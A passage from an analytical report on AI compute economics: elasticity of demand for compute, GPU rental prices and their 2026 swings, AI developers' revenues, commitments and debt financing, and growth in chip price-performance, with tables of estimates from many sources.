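| Same | Same | Compares providers of one model on one date, allowing for lasting differences between providers | 1.11 |
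| Tokens from all models on OpenRouter | November 2024 to November 2025 | Compares cost and use across different models | Weak relation, not an elasticity |
| Amazon's early cloud service | 2013 | Demand for one company's public cloud | 1.2 |
| Groups of virtual machines | Paper from 2026 | Average response to each group's own price | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| Spot and on-demand machines | Paper from 2025 | Market that offers both kinds of rental | About 0.5 |

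Most of the estimates are close to 1 or below it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The two OpenRouter estimates above 1 reflect competition between sellers of the same model, and the cloud estimates cover markets where much of the computing is unrelated to AI.

### Tokens, machine-hours and chips

Forecasting AI progress requires an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for compute. The number of tokens bought is a poor measure of that demand, because a large model uses far more compute per token than a small one. Suppose the price of compute halves and a company responds by switching to a model that needs twice as much compute per token. If it buys the same number of tokens as before, its bill stays the same but its demand for compute doubles, which is an elasticity of 1.

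Customers seem to have used much of the saving from falling AI prices to move to better models. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the 2026 journal article as finding that firms move to more capable models as prices fall. On the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues use, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The average price of an input token stayed close to $1 that year, although models of any given quality were getting much cheaper.

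The OpenRouter regressions compare providers of the same model, so they exclude upgrades to more capable models. If upgrades usually require more compute per token, demand for compute is more elastic than demand for tokens. The direction of this effect is fairly clear, but its size is unknown because better training and software can improve models without more compute.

The other costs of producing a token, by contrast, make demand for chips less elastic than demand for tokens. With the illustrative values used earlier for derived demand, including a 60% cost share for chips, a token elasticity of 1.11 would imply a chip elasticity of about 0.75, and a token elasticity of 0.44 would imply about 0.34. Both calculations leave out upgrades to larger models.

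Machine rentals are a closer measure of compute than tokens are, but a customer can rent more or fewer hours without anyone buying or scrapping a chip. A cloud company with idle machines can meet higher demand from its existing stock. It orders more chips only if it expects the demand to last, and it may order them before any customer has asked for more capacity.

AI developers also buy chips for training, which neither token sales nor most cloud bills capture. When a developer decides how large to make its next training run, it considers its competitors and the revenue the model might earn in a year or two. If training compute gets cheaper, the developer could save the money or spend the same amount on a larger run, which would imply an elasticity of 1. Spending the same amount seems more likely while developers believe that larger runs give them an advantage, but none of the studies above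 measures how training demand responds to price.

For the argument about delay, an elasticity near or below 1 would mean that slower hardware progress doesn't also shrink chip budgets. The estimates suggest an elasticity in that range over weeks or months, but they don't establish whether it holds over a decade.

### Assumed elasticities

Some papers assume price elasticities for groups of buyers instead of estimating them. *AI Token Futures Market (2026)*, which proposes financial contracts on the price of tokens, divides demand into four groups. It treats independent developers as highly sensitive to price, users of consumer chatbots as moderately sensitive, businesses that build AI into their software as fairly insensitive, and robots and other systems that need AI continuously as the least sensitive. It predicts that total demand will become less elastic as the last two groups grow, so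 changes in supply will cause larger swings in price.

The prediction follows from the assumptions. Total elasticity is the average of the groups' elasticities, weighted by how much each group buys. If half of demand has an elasticity of 2 and the other half 0.4, the total is 1.2. If the less price-sensitive group grows to 80% of demand, the total falls to 0.72. A simulation built on these numbers would always reproduce that decline, so its results would not be evidence that real buyers behave this way.

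The ranking is plausible, since a company that has built a product around a model can't easily stop paying for it. But in the cloud estimates that Hull and Sattath collected from Jin, Peng and Wang, large customers were the only category with an elasticity above 1. Large customers have more to gain from assigning engineers to cut their bills, and the same may be true of the few companies that buy most AI chips.

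## What chip prices, AI revenue and borrowing show, 2023 to 2026

AI chips are also rented, and rents have swung widely since 2023. Together, rents and company accounts show how well buyers have coped with rising costs so far, but they are less useful for predicting what buyers would do if chips stopped improving.

### Rents up to October 2026

Much of the renting goes through "neoclouds", specialist companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that buy AI chips and rent them out. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most rentals last at least six months at privately negotiated prices, so the hourly prices on public websites cover a small part of the market. Those prices can also stay flat while demand changes, because providers tend to fix an on-demand price and let the number of idle machines vary.

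The first shortage, in 2023 and 2024, ended in a glut. In October 2024, KrASIA described an oversupply of computing power and tumbling rental prices. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that small new providers were cutting prices to win the few customers who weren't already tied to a big cloud company. Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud costs, found that one type of H100 rental was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024. Prices for one-year H100 contracts then rose almost 40% from their low in October 2025 to March 2026, although Cast AI's co-founder had expected another sharp decline, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*.

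Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) arrived, since Blackwell does the same work for less. But demand for AI agents and open models grew faster than the supply of new chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 chips of the H100's generation in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the hourly rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports a 48% rise in Blackwell spot rents in two months, using data from Ornn, a company that tracks rental prices.

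B200 spot rents fell 31% in three weeks in June, according to *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026), before climbing again. By late October, rents had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 since January, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year.

| Date | Rental | Price per chip per hour |
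|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| About February 2026 | Blackwell, spot | $2.75 |
| April 2026 | Blackwell, spot | $4.08 |
| 30 May 2026 | B200, spot | $6.11 |
| 21 June 2026 | B200, spot | $4.22 |

Trackers differ on how much rents rose. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites figures from another tracker, Silicon Data, that put the B200's rent at just under $5 at the start of the year and between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, a rise of perhaps 15%. All the trackers show an increase, but a calculation that relied on its exact size would be unreliable.

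The memory shortage made new chips more expensive too. AInauten's *Nvidia Notifies Customers About AI-Related Price Hikes* reports that Nvidia told its largest customers in August about a server price increase of more than 15%, as memory costs soared. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some neoclouds then delayed or abandoned projects, which kept some chips off the rental market. If a buyer doubles its spending while prices rise 15%, it gets only 1.74 times as much hardware.

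### The fall in November

In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooling in prices. Its main example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which rents chips to rival AI developers. SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Anthropic also would not renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those chips to new tenants for about $5 an hour, below Ornn's market price of $6.53. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) notes that neither company has confirmed this, and Musk says Anthropic will probably keep renting and wants more.

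On 30 November, The Information reported that server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear unsold stock. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarises the report. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said rents on multi-year leases of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. The head of another company, Featherless AI, had just agreed three- to five-year leases at rents up to 20% below October's. At a GPU contract trading event, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

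In December, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that some AI companies regretted renting so much computing power and were trying to resell it, including a well-known start-up with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue. On 4 December, SemiAnalysis posted that contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in November. Musk replied that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large groups with fast networking. He then asked anyone with working GB300s to rent them to SpaceX, as IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* recounts. Musk both sells computing time and wants to buy it, so his account of the market isn't neutral, but large groups of well-connected chips are a different product from small ones.

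Rents in Ornn's index fell from their recent peaks by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). H200 and B200 rents had earlier risen by 160% and 120%, so they were still about twice their January level. That may be why TechCrunch described rents as fairly stable on 3 December.

SpaceX's price cut also looks less dramatic compared with what its large customers pay. Dwarkesh Patel cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 per chip per hour. Analysts at New Street Research therefore think SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices into line with those of large customers. Even at full occupancy, the 50,000 H200s would earn only about $180 million a month, compared with the roughly $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once all of Anthropic's capacity arrives.

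The fall in multi-year rents may be more serious, because the price of a five-year lease depends on what both sides expect the chips to earn over most of their lives. So far, the evidence for this fall comes mainly from one anonymous executive and one recent deal.

### What rents can't reveal

Rents and the number of chips in use both rose for most of 2026, so the demand curve must have shifted, but its steepness remains unknown. Suppose rents double while the amount of compute triples. On the constant-elasticity curve used earlier, A (everything other than price that affects demand) must then have grown by a factor of 3 × 2^e, which is 4.2 if the elasticity e is 0.5, 6 if it is 1, and 12 if it is 2. The same rise in rents and compute is consistent with all three elasticities.

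Estimating the slope of the demand curve requires a change in supply that is unrelated to demand. The memory shortage is a poor test because demand for coding agents surged in the same weeks. New US rules that stop Chinese companies using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres are a better test, since they should free up chips for American customers. If the rules added 5% to the chips for rent in the United States and rents fell 10% as a result, the elasticity of demand would be a little under 0.5.

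But nobody has published the number of chips involved, and a lot else was changing in November. In June, JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, which gave buyers a reason to wait for cheaper chips. For at least a few months, buyers who are waiting can't be distinguished from buyers who no longer need chips.

Comparing rents with token prices doesn't settle the question either. From late August, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Parekh treats this as short-term support for the Jevons effect, in which cheaper tokens increased use so much that chips became scarcer. But Anthropic may have accepted lower margins, its software may have started producing more tokens per chip, and demand may have shifted as well.

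### How buyers responded

During the spring shortage, AI developers rationed their customers. Anthropic metered use at busy times, and The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) lists new limits at GitHub and the coding company Windsurf. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free computing power for coding and business products. Rationing kept use below what customers wanted at the going price. Sora's closure shows what gets cut first when compute is scarce, and a higher price would probably cut the same things.

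AI developers seem to have responded little to price in the short run. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term rates, presumably because turning customers away would have cost it more.

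Buyers also accepted stricter terms. Around the end of 2025, CoreWeave raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that suppliers were still demanding multi-year contracts and larger down payments in October 2026. Companies that sign longer contracts at higher prices probably fear that waiting will cost more.

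Businesses that buy tokens have been quicker to economise. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, after about 5,000 engineers took up Anthropic's coding tool, and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. An employee at the cap buys half as many tokens if the price doubles, which is an elasticity of 1. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, found that some of its customers had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September.

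In Ramp's data, the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Token spending jumped 42% in July and then barely grew for two months. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price fell another 21% in a month, while AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded that "Jevons paradox broke", a quotation that Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) repeats.

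If nothing else had changed, flat spending at a lower price would mean an elasticity close to 1. The October figures imply that customers bought about 29% more tokens. Dividing the logarithm of that change by the logarithm of the price change gives an elasticity of 1.07. But in the week ending 15 November, spending was up 12% and volume 27% from a month earlier, which gives 1.9 by the same calculation. Buyers' sensitivity to price can't have nearly doubled in a few weeks. Demand was probably shifting from month to month, and the average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models. Glyman acknowledged that the slowdown might be temporary.

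Anthropic's reported decision to give up the H200s does not clearly show that it overbought. It may be switching to newer chips that do the same work for less money, without reducing its use of compute. The start-ups reselling capacity are better evidence of overbuying, since they apparently have no use for chips they have committed to pay for.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters and grew 47% in the third. The company's net loss of $104 billion over nine months came mostly from accounting changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, which included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching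 charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's compute costs are growing more slowly than its sales. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year. This puts them at about $19 billion, or 56% of revenue. A year earlier, Anthropic was spending about $1.70 on compute for every dollar of revenue.

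OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue was roughly $13 billion in 2025 and about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up by half from the second quarter. It still had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports. In October, documents shared with investors put its annualised revenue close to $50 billion, after earlier reports of about $70 billion. A person familiar with the matter said the $70 billion figure included gross revenue from partnerships, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

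Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, which the company looks able to pay from its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Paying for later years depends on revenue it doesn't have yet. OpenAI's data-centre commitments come to roughly $600 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026). The company has told investors it expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026.

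The largest cloud companies can draw on profits from their other businesses. By mid-2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had announced plans for a combined $660 billion to $690 billion of capital spending that year, according to *AI Infrastructure & Datacenter*. That is nearly double the 2025 total, and about three-quarters of it is for AI.

Everyone else relies more on borrowing. Typically a neocloud signs a four- or five-year contract with an AI developer and uses it to secure a loan of the same length. A large cloud company may also promise to pay if the developer doesn't. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* reports that SpaceX has arranged a $40 billion lease for GPUs and related equipment with a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips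 and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which is guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom.

These arrangements protect lenders from a fall in rents for as long as the customer pays. But repayment of much of the debt depends on the same few customers, and some of their contracts are easier to end than the loans. Anthropic and Google can end their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period, while the chips they rent take years to pay off.

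Epoch AI's finding that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle still looks right for the strongest borrowers, but others are having more trouble raising money. Oracle was borrowing $1.64 billion every working day in late 2025, and a measure of the risk on its debt had reached a three-year high, according to *Mind The GAAP* (DSHR's Blog, 2025). OpenAI has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and secured $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (The Paypers, 2026).

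### What $40 billion of chips has to earn

Suppose a cloud company spends $40 billion, the size of the SpaceX lease, on installed AI chips. The chips last five years and then have no resale value. The company borrows the whole amount at 8% and repays it in equal yearly instalments:

40 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^−5) = $10.0 billion a year

This covers the wear on the chips (depreciation) and the interest. If electricity, space and staff cost another $3 billion a year, the total is $13 billion. To keep 20% of its rental revenue as profit, the company has to charge 13 / 0.8, or about $16.3 billion a year. If the AI developer that rents the chips spends 56% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did, it has to sell about $29 billion of AI services a year.

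| Chip life | Interest rate | Yearly rent needed | Yearly AI sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 8% | $14.6 billion | $26 billion |
| 5 years | 8% | $16.3 billion | $29 billion |
| 5 years | 12% | $17.6 billion | $31 billion |
| 3 years | 8% | $23.2 billion | $41 billion |

The life of the chips matters much more than the interest rate. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming that chips last longer than they do. The rise in A100 rents is evidence against his claim for now, since a six-year-old chip that customers still rent hasn't reached the end of its life. But once there are enough new chips, an old one is worth running only while its rent covers its electricity and space.

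Current rents appear to be comfortably above the minimum that chip owners need. If each installed chip costs $60,000 (an illustrative figure), $40 billion buys about 670,000 of them, and the five-year case at 8% interest requires a rent of about $2.80 an hour per chip. Google pays SpaceX about four times that. Many long contracts must be much closer to the minimum, though, because SemiAnalysis estimates that they typically return 13% to 19% a year.

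The harder test is whether AI sales can support the industry's total spending. About $450 billion of the five companies' planned spending for 2026 is for AI. At the same ratio of sales to spending, that would require about $330 billion of AI sales a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together were selling at a rate of about $108 billion a year in the third quarter. This comparison is too harsh in some ways, because part of the money goes on buildings that last for decades, and many of the chips run the companies' own products, such as search and advertising. But the $330 billion a year would support only one year's purchases. If spending stayed at its 2026 level for five years, the sales needed would rise to about $1.6 trillion a year.

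### Growing demand or premature orders

On an optimistic reading of these figures, AI earns enough to pay for its chips and will keep doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI together increased their revenue by nearly half in a single quarter. If their growth slowed to a doubling every year, their combined revenue would still reach $330 billion in a little over a year and a half. Customers may also be able to pay more than they do now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers got $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. SemiAnalysis considers it settled that AI tools are valuable to businesses and puts the returns at five to ten times the cost, but its evidence is mostly its own experience as an enthusiastic user.

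The pessimistic interpretation is that borrowing and speculative orders have outpaced use. Neoclouds that see prices rising buy hardware early to avoid paying more later, which pushes prices up again and makes demand look stronger than it is. Actual demand comes from a narrow group. Ramp finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. If investors became more cautious, AI developers could lose funding and customers at the same time. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from metered use, so its revenue would fall quickly if customers cut back.

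Ramp's economists compared token use across days of the week to look for agents working around the clock, which were expected to broaden demand. Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. This suggests that people still start and supervise most of the work. But OpenRouter counted about five times as many tokens from agents as from humans in August. Both findings can be right if employees launch agents during office hours, though many chips would then be used less at weekends.

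Based on the figures so far, AI companies can probably pay for the chips they already use. The evidence that they can pay for everything on order is much weaker because it consists largely of growth forecasts. The most useful missing figure is the share of installed chips doing paid work, especially at the largest cloud companies, since the rental indices draw mostly on neoclouds. Dollar spending on tokens by businesses outside the top 1% would show whether demand is spreading. Rents on leases up for renewal in 2027 would show what customers will pay once the next wave of chips has arrived.

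If chip rental prices fall while the chips stay busy and spending keeps rising, cheaper compute is probably finding new uses. If the chips instead sit idle and spending is flat, companies ordered too early, and chip purchases would probably drop until use caught up.

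## How fast the computing power a dollar buys has grown

If AI companies stop raising their chip budgets, the compute they buy each year can grow only as fast as price-performance. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that price-performance had grown 49% a year since 2023, up from around 30% in its earlier estimate, Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024). A dollar buys ten times as much computing power after almost nine years at 30% growth, but after less than six at 49%. The estimates differ partly because researchers choose different chips, prices, number formats and years.

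### Chips sold from 2023 to 2025

The 49% estimate covers 24 AI chips, most of them from Nvidia, AMD and Google. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that buyers spend more on therefore count for more. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300 but only $0.6 billion on the H100 and the similar H200. The GB300 offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

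Performance per dollar rose 49% a year on a trend line through the twelve quarters (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), but growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024, most spending went to H100s and H200s, and performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. It then grew at roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for almost four-fifths of spending, and average performance per dollar rose only 2% to 3% between the third and fourth quarters.

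Almost all the growth came from this switch. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave about 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023, because its price had fallen while other prices rose. So the 49% mostly reflects one change of product generation, and it also depends on how one measures the slope. The average rose by a factor of 2.5 between the first and last quarters, or about 40% a year over two and three-quarter years. The fitted line is steeper because the average was nearly level at the start and end of the period and rose sharply in between.

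Epoch AI's longer comparison supports the higher rate. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is again a gain of 49% a year. But this comparison involves only two chips, and the result varies considerably with how their performance is measured.

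### Operations and bits

Chips do more operations per second with shorter numbers, so Epoch AI compares chips that use different formats by this measure:

performance = operations per second × bits per number

Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its designers then let each arithmetic unit handle two 8-bit numbers instead of one 16-bit number. The chip now does 2,000 trillion operations per second. But the measure multiplies operations per second by bits per number, and 1,000 × 16 and 2,000 × 8 are both 16,000, so halving the bits alone doesn't raise it.

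Nvidia's newest chips don't fit this pattern. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the B300 does about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, which is 3.1 times as many instead of twice as many. A chip's rating is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, in whichever format gives the highest result. The B300 scores 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit format raises its rating by more than half. A customer whose model needs 8-bit numbers gets none of that extra performance.

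If the GB300 has the same ratio between formats, rating it at 8 bits cuts its advantage over the P100 from 37-fold to about 24-fold, or 42% a year. Counting plain operations increases the advantage. The P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has 4, so a dollar buys about 148 times as many operations, a gain of 74% a year. A developer that moved its work from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would have gained roughly that much.

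Number formats make a similar difference across a wider range of chips. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Epoch AI's hardware data to estimate the trend in GPU costs for *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a study of whether websites should store AI-generated images or make them again on request. They found that the price of a given speed falls 30% a year at 16 bits, and 41% a year if each chip uses the lowest-precision format it supports. A dollar therefore buys 43% more speed each year at 16 bits (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), and 69% more if each chip uses its lowest-precision format.

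### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each specification. The FP16, FP32 and FP64 formats store each number in 16, 32 and 64 bits, respectively.

| Specification | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.43 | 62% |
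| FP32 speed | 1.67 | 51% |
| FP64 speed | 2.05 to 3.79 | 40% to 20% |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 23% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 23% |
| Release price | 5.03 | 15% |
| Power rating | 15 | 5% |

FP64 matters for scientific computing but hardly at all for AI, and Nvidia has devoted less and less of the chip to it. FP64 has two doubling times, one for GPUs with many FP64 units and one for GPUs with few.

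Because prices also rose, performance per dollar grew more slowly than speed, by 40.8% a year at FP16 and 31.3% at FP32. Many newer chips can skip part of the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero, a feature called sparsity support. Counting this feature raises the growth rates to 49.7% and 39.6%, but many models don't have zeros in the right places to use it.

Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust prices for inflation, as Epoch AI does to get its 49%. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's estimate is 45%, only about four percentage points from the FP16 figure. The two estimates are this close even though Del Sozzo and colleagues studied nineteen years of Nvidia releases and Epoch AI studied three years of sales by several companies.

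However, Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for the older chips in the FP16 trend, because Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016. Missing prices are a bigger weakness. The per-dollar trends leave out about a third of the GPUs because large customers negotiate privately and Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips.

### Memory bandwidth

A chip can't run at its peak speed unless data reaches its arithmetic units in time. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its main memory each second. It matters most when a model is writing text, because the chip must reread all the model's parameters for each new token, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean explain.

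A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. A B300 can read 7,700 gigabytes a second, so reading the whole model takes about 9 milliseconds. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations for the whole model, which the chip can do at 8 bits in about 0.03 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

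Companies avoid much of this waste by serving many users together, since the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. In this example, with about 290 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each user's text and must read them for every token, so each additional user adds to the data it must read.

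This imbalance has been getting worse. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 speed per unit of bandwidth grew 32.5% a year. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) compares Nvidia's leading chips from the A100 of 2020 to the B300 of 2025. Over that period, computing speed grew about 64% a year and bandwidth about 31%.

Because chips also became more expensive, bandwidth per dollar grew slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it grew at most 7.8% a year, which means it took more than nine years to double. Hardware would have become cheaper just as slowly for a task that depended entirely on bandwidth and couldn't use numbers with fewer bits. Few tasks are that extreme, though, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the data a chip has to read.

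More recent evidence suggests that bandwidth hasn't held back AI agents as much as these trends imply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the total capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures aren't per dollar, but both increases came from the same chip purchases, so the agent capacity a dollar buys probably grew faster than the 8-bit computing capacity it buys.

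### Why older estimates were lower

Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that the price of computing appeared to be falling much more slowly than before. A tenfold fall was taking about twelve years (a 21% annual gain in computing power per dollar), compared with about four years (78% a year) over the previous couple of decades. Grace had little confidence in the data because different sources gave conflicting prices and speeds for the same hardware.

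Epoch AI later examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many made for gaming. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a gain of 33% a year. The gain was 40% a year for GPUs common in machine-learning research and 27% for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. The 40% figure doesn't necessarily mean that machine-learning chips improved faster than others. Researchers used middling GPUs at first and later moved to better ones, which would make the trend steeper even if every kind of GPU improved at the same rate. The difference between 33% and 40% was also not statistically significant.

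The number format could matter as much as the selection of chips. In older work that Epoch AI reviewed, Bergal (2019) estimated growth of 17% a year for FP32 and 47% for FP16 operations that combine a multiplication with an addition, though the higher figure rested on only nine data points. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the best-value chip also depends on the format. An AMD gaming card had the best FP32 price-performance, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value with 4-bit numbers.

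Even for the same number format, growth estimates depend on how a study treats special hardware. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre chips have had tensor cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one step. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core speeds for every chip that has them, because tensor cores and ordinary arithmetic units share the chip's limited space. Epoch AI treats tensor cores as an additional improvement outside the main trend, and its data also cover many chips that few AI companies use. It finds that FP16 speed grew 36% a year, against 62% in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study. The estimates for speed per dollar are much closer, at 30% and 41% for FP16 and 30% and 31% for FP32.

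The figures also depend on what the price includes. For its older estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the 30% also reflects the cost of the equipment around the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 complete systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, which is a factor of 2.52 a year, while hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by only 26% a year.

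Much higher numbers usually come from combining several favourable choices. In 2024 Nvidia's Jensen Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that this compares the P100's 16-bit speed of 19 trillion operations per second with the B200's 4-bit speed with sparsity, 20,000 trillion. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the B200 does 2,250 trillion, which is a 118-fold gain, or 82% a year. That gain does not account for the B200's higher price.

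| Source | Hardware | Measure | Gain per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | FP16 speed | 43% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | Speed in each chip's lowest-precision format | 69% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 speed | 41% |
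| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32 speed | 31% |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs, including servers | Computing performance | 30% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Complete AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | System performance | 26% |
| Epoch AI | Machine-learning GPUs, 2010–2023 | FP32 speed | 39% |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 speed | 33% |
| Grace | Processors up to 2017 | Theoretical speed and benchmark scores | 21% |

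For a forecast covering ten years or more, a past trend of 30% to 40% a year seems a safer starting point than 49%. Long-term estimates that use a single number format mostly fall in or near that range. The 49% figure partly reflects one rapid switch to Blackwell and unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Extrapolating even the lower range assumes that engineers will keep finding improvements as large as past ones.

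### What the estimates leave out

Nearly all these figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Training an AI model typically uses between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a new chip has twice the peak speed per dollar of an old one, but software uses only 35% of that peak, compared with 45% on the old chip. The real gain is then a factor of 2 × 35 / 45, or about 1.56. Better software could also make the real gain larger than the gain in peak speed per dollar.

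One alternative is to measure the cost of useful output. Tom's Hardware describes InferenceMAX, a benchmark that runs real models on different chips and reports the total cost of ownership per million tokens. Tracking such results over a long period would come closer to measuring what AI companies care about, although it would mix software improvements with hardware ones.

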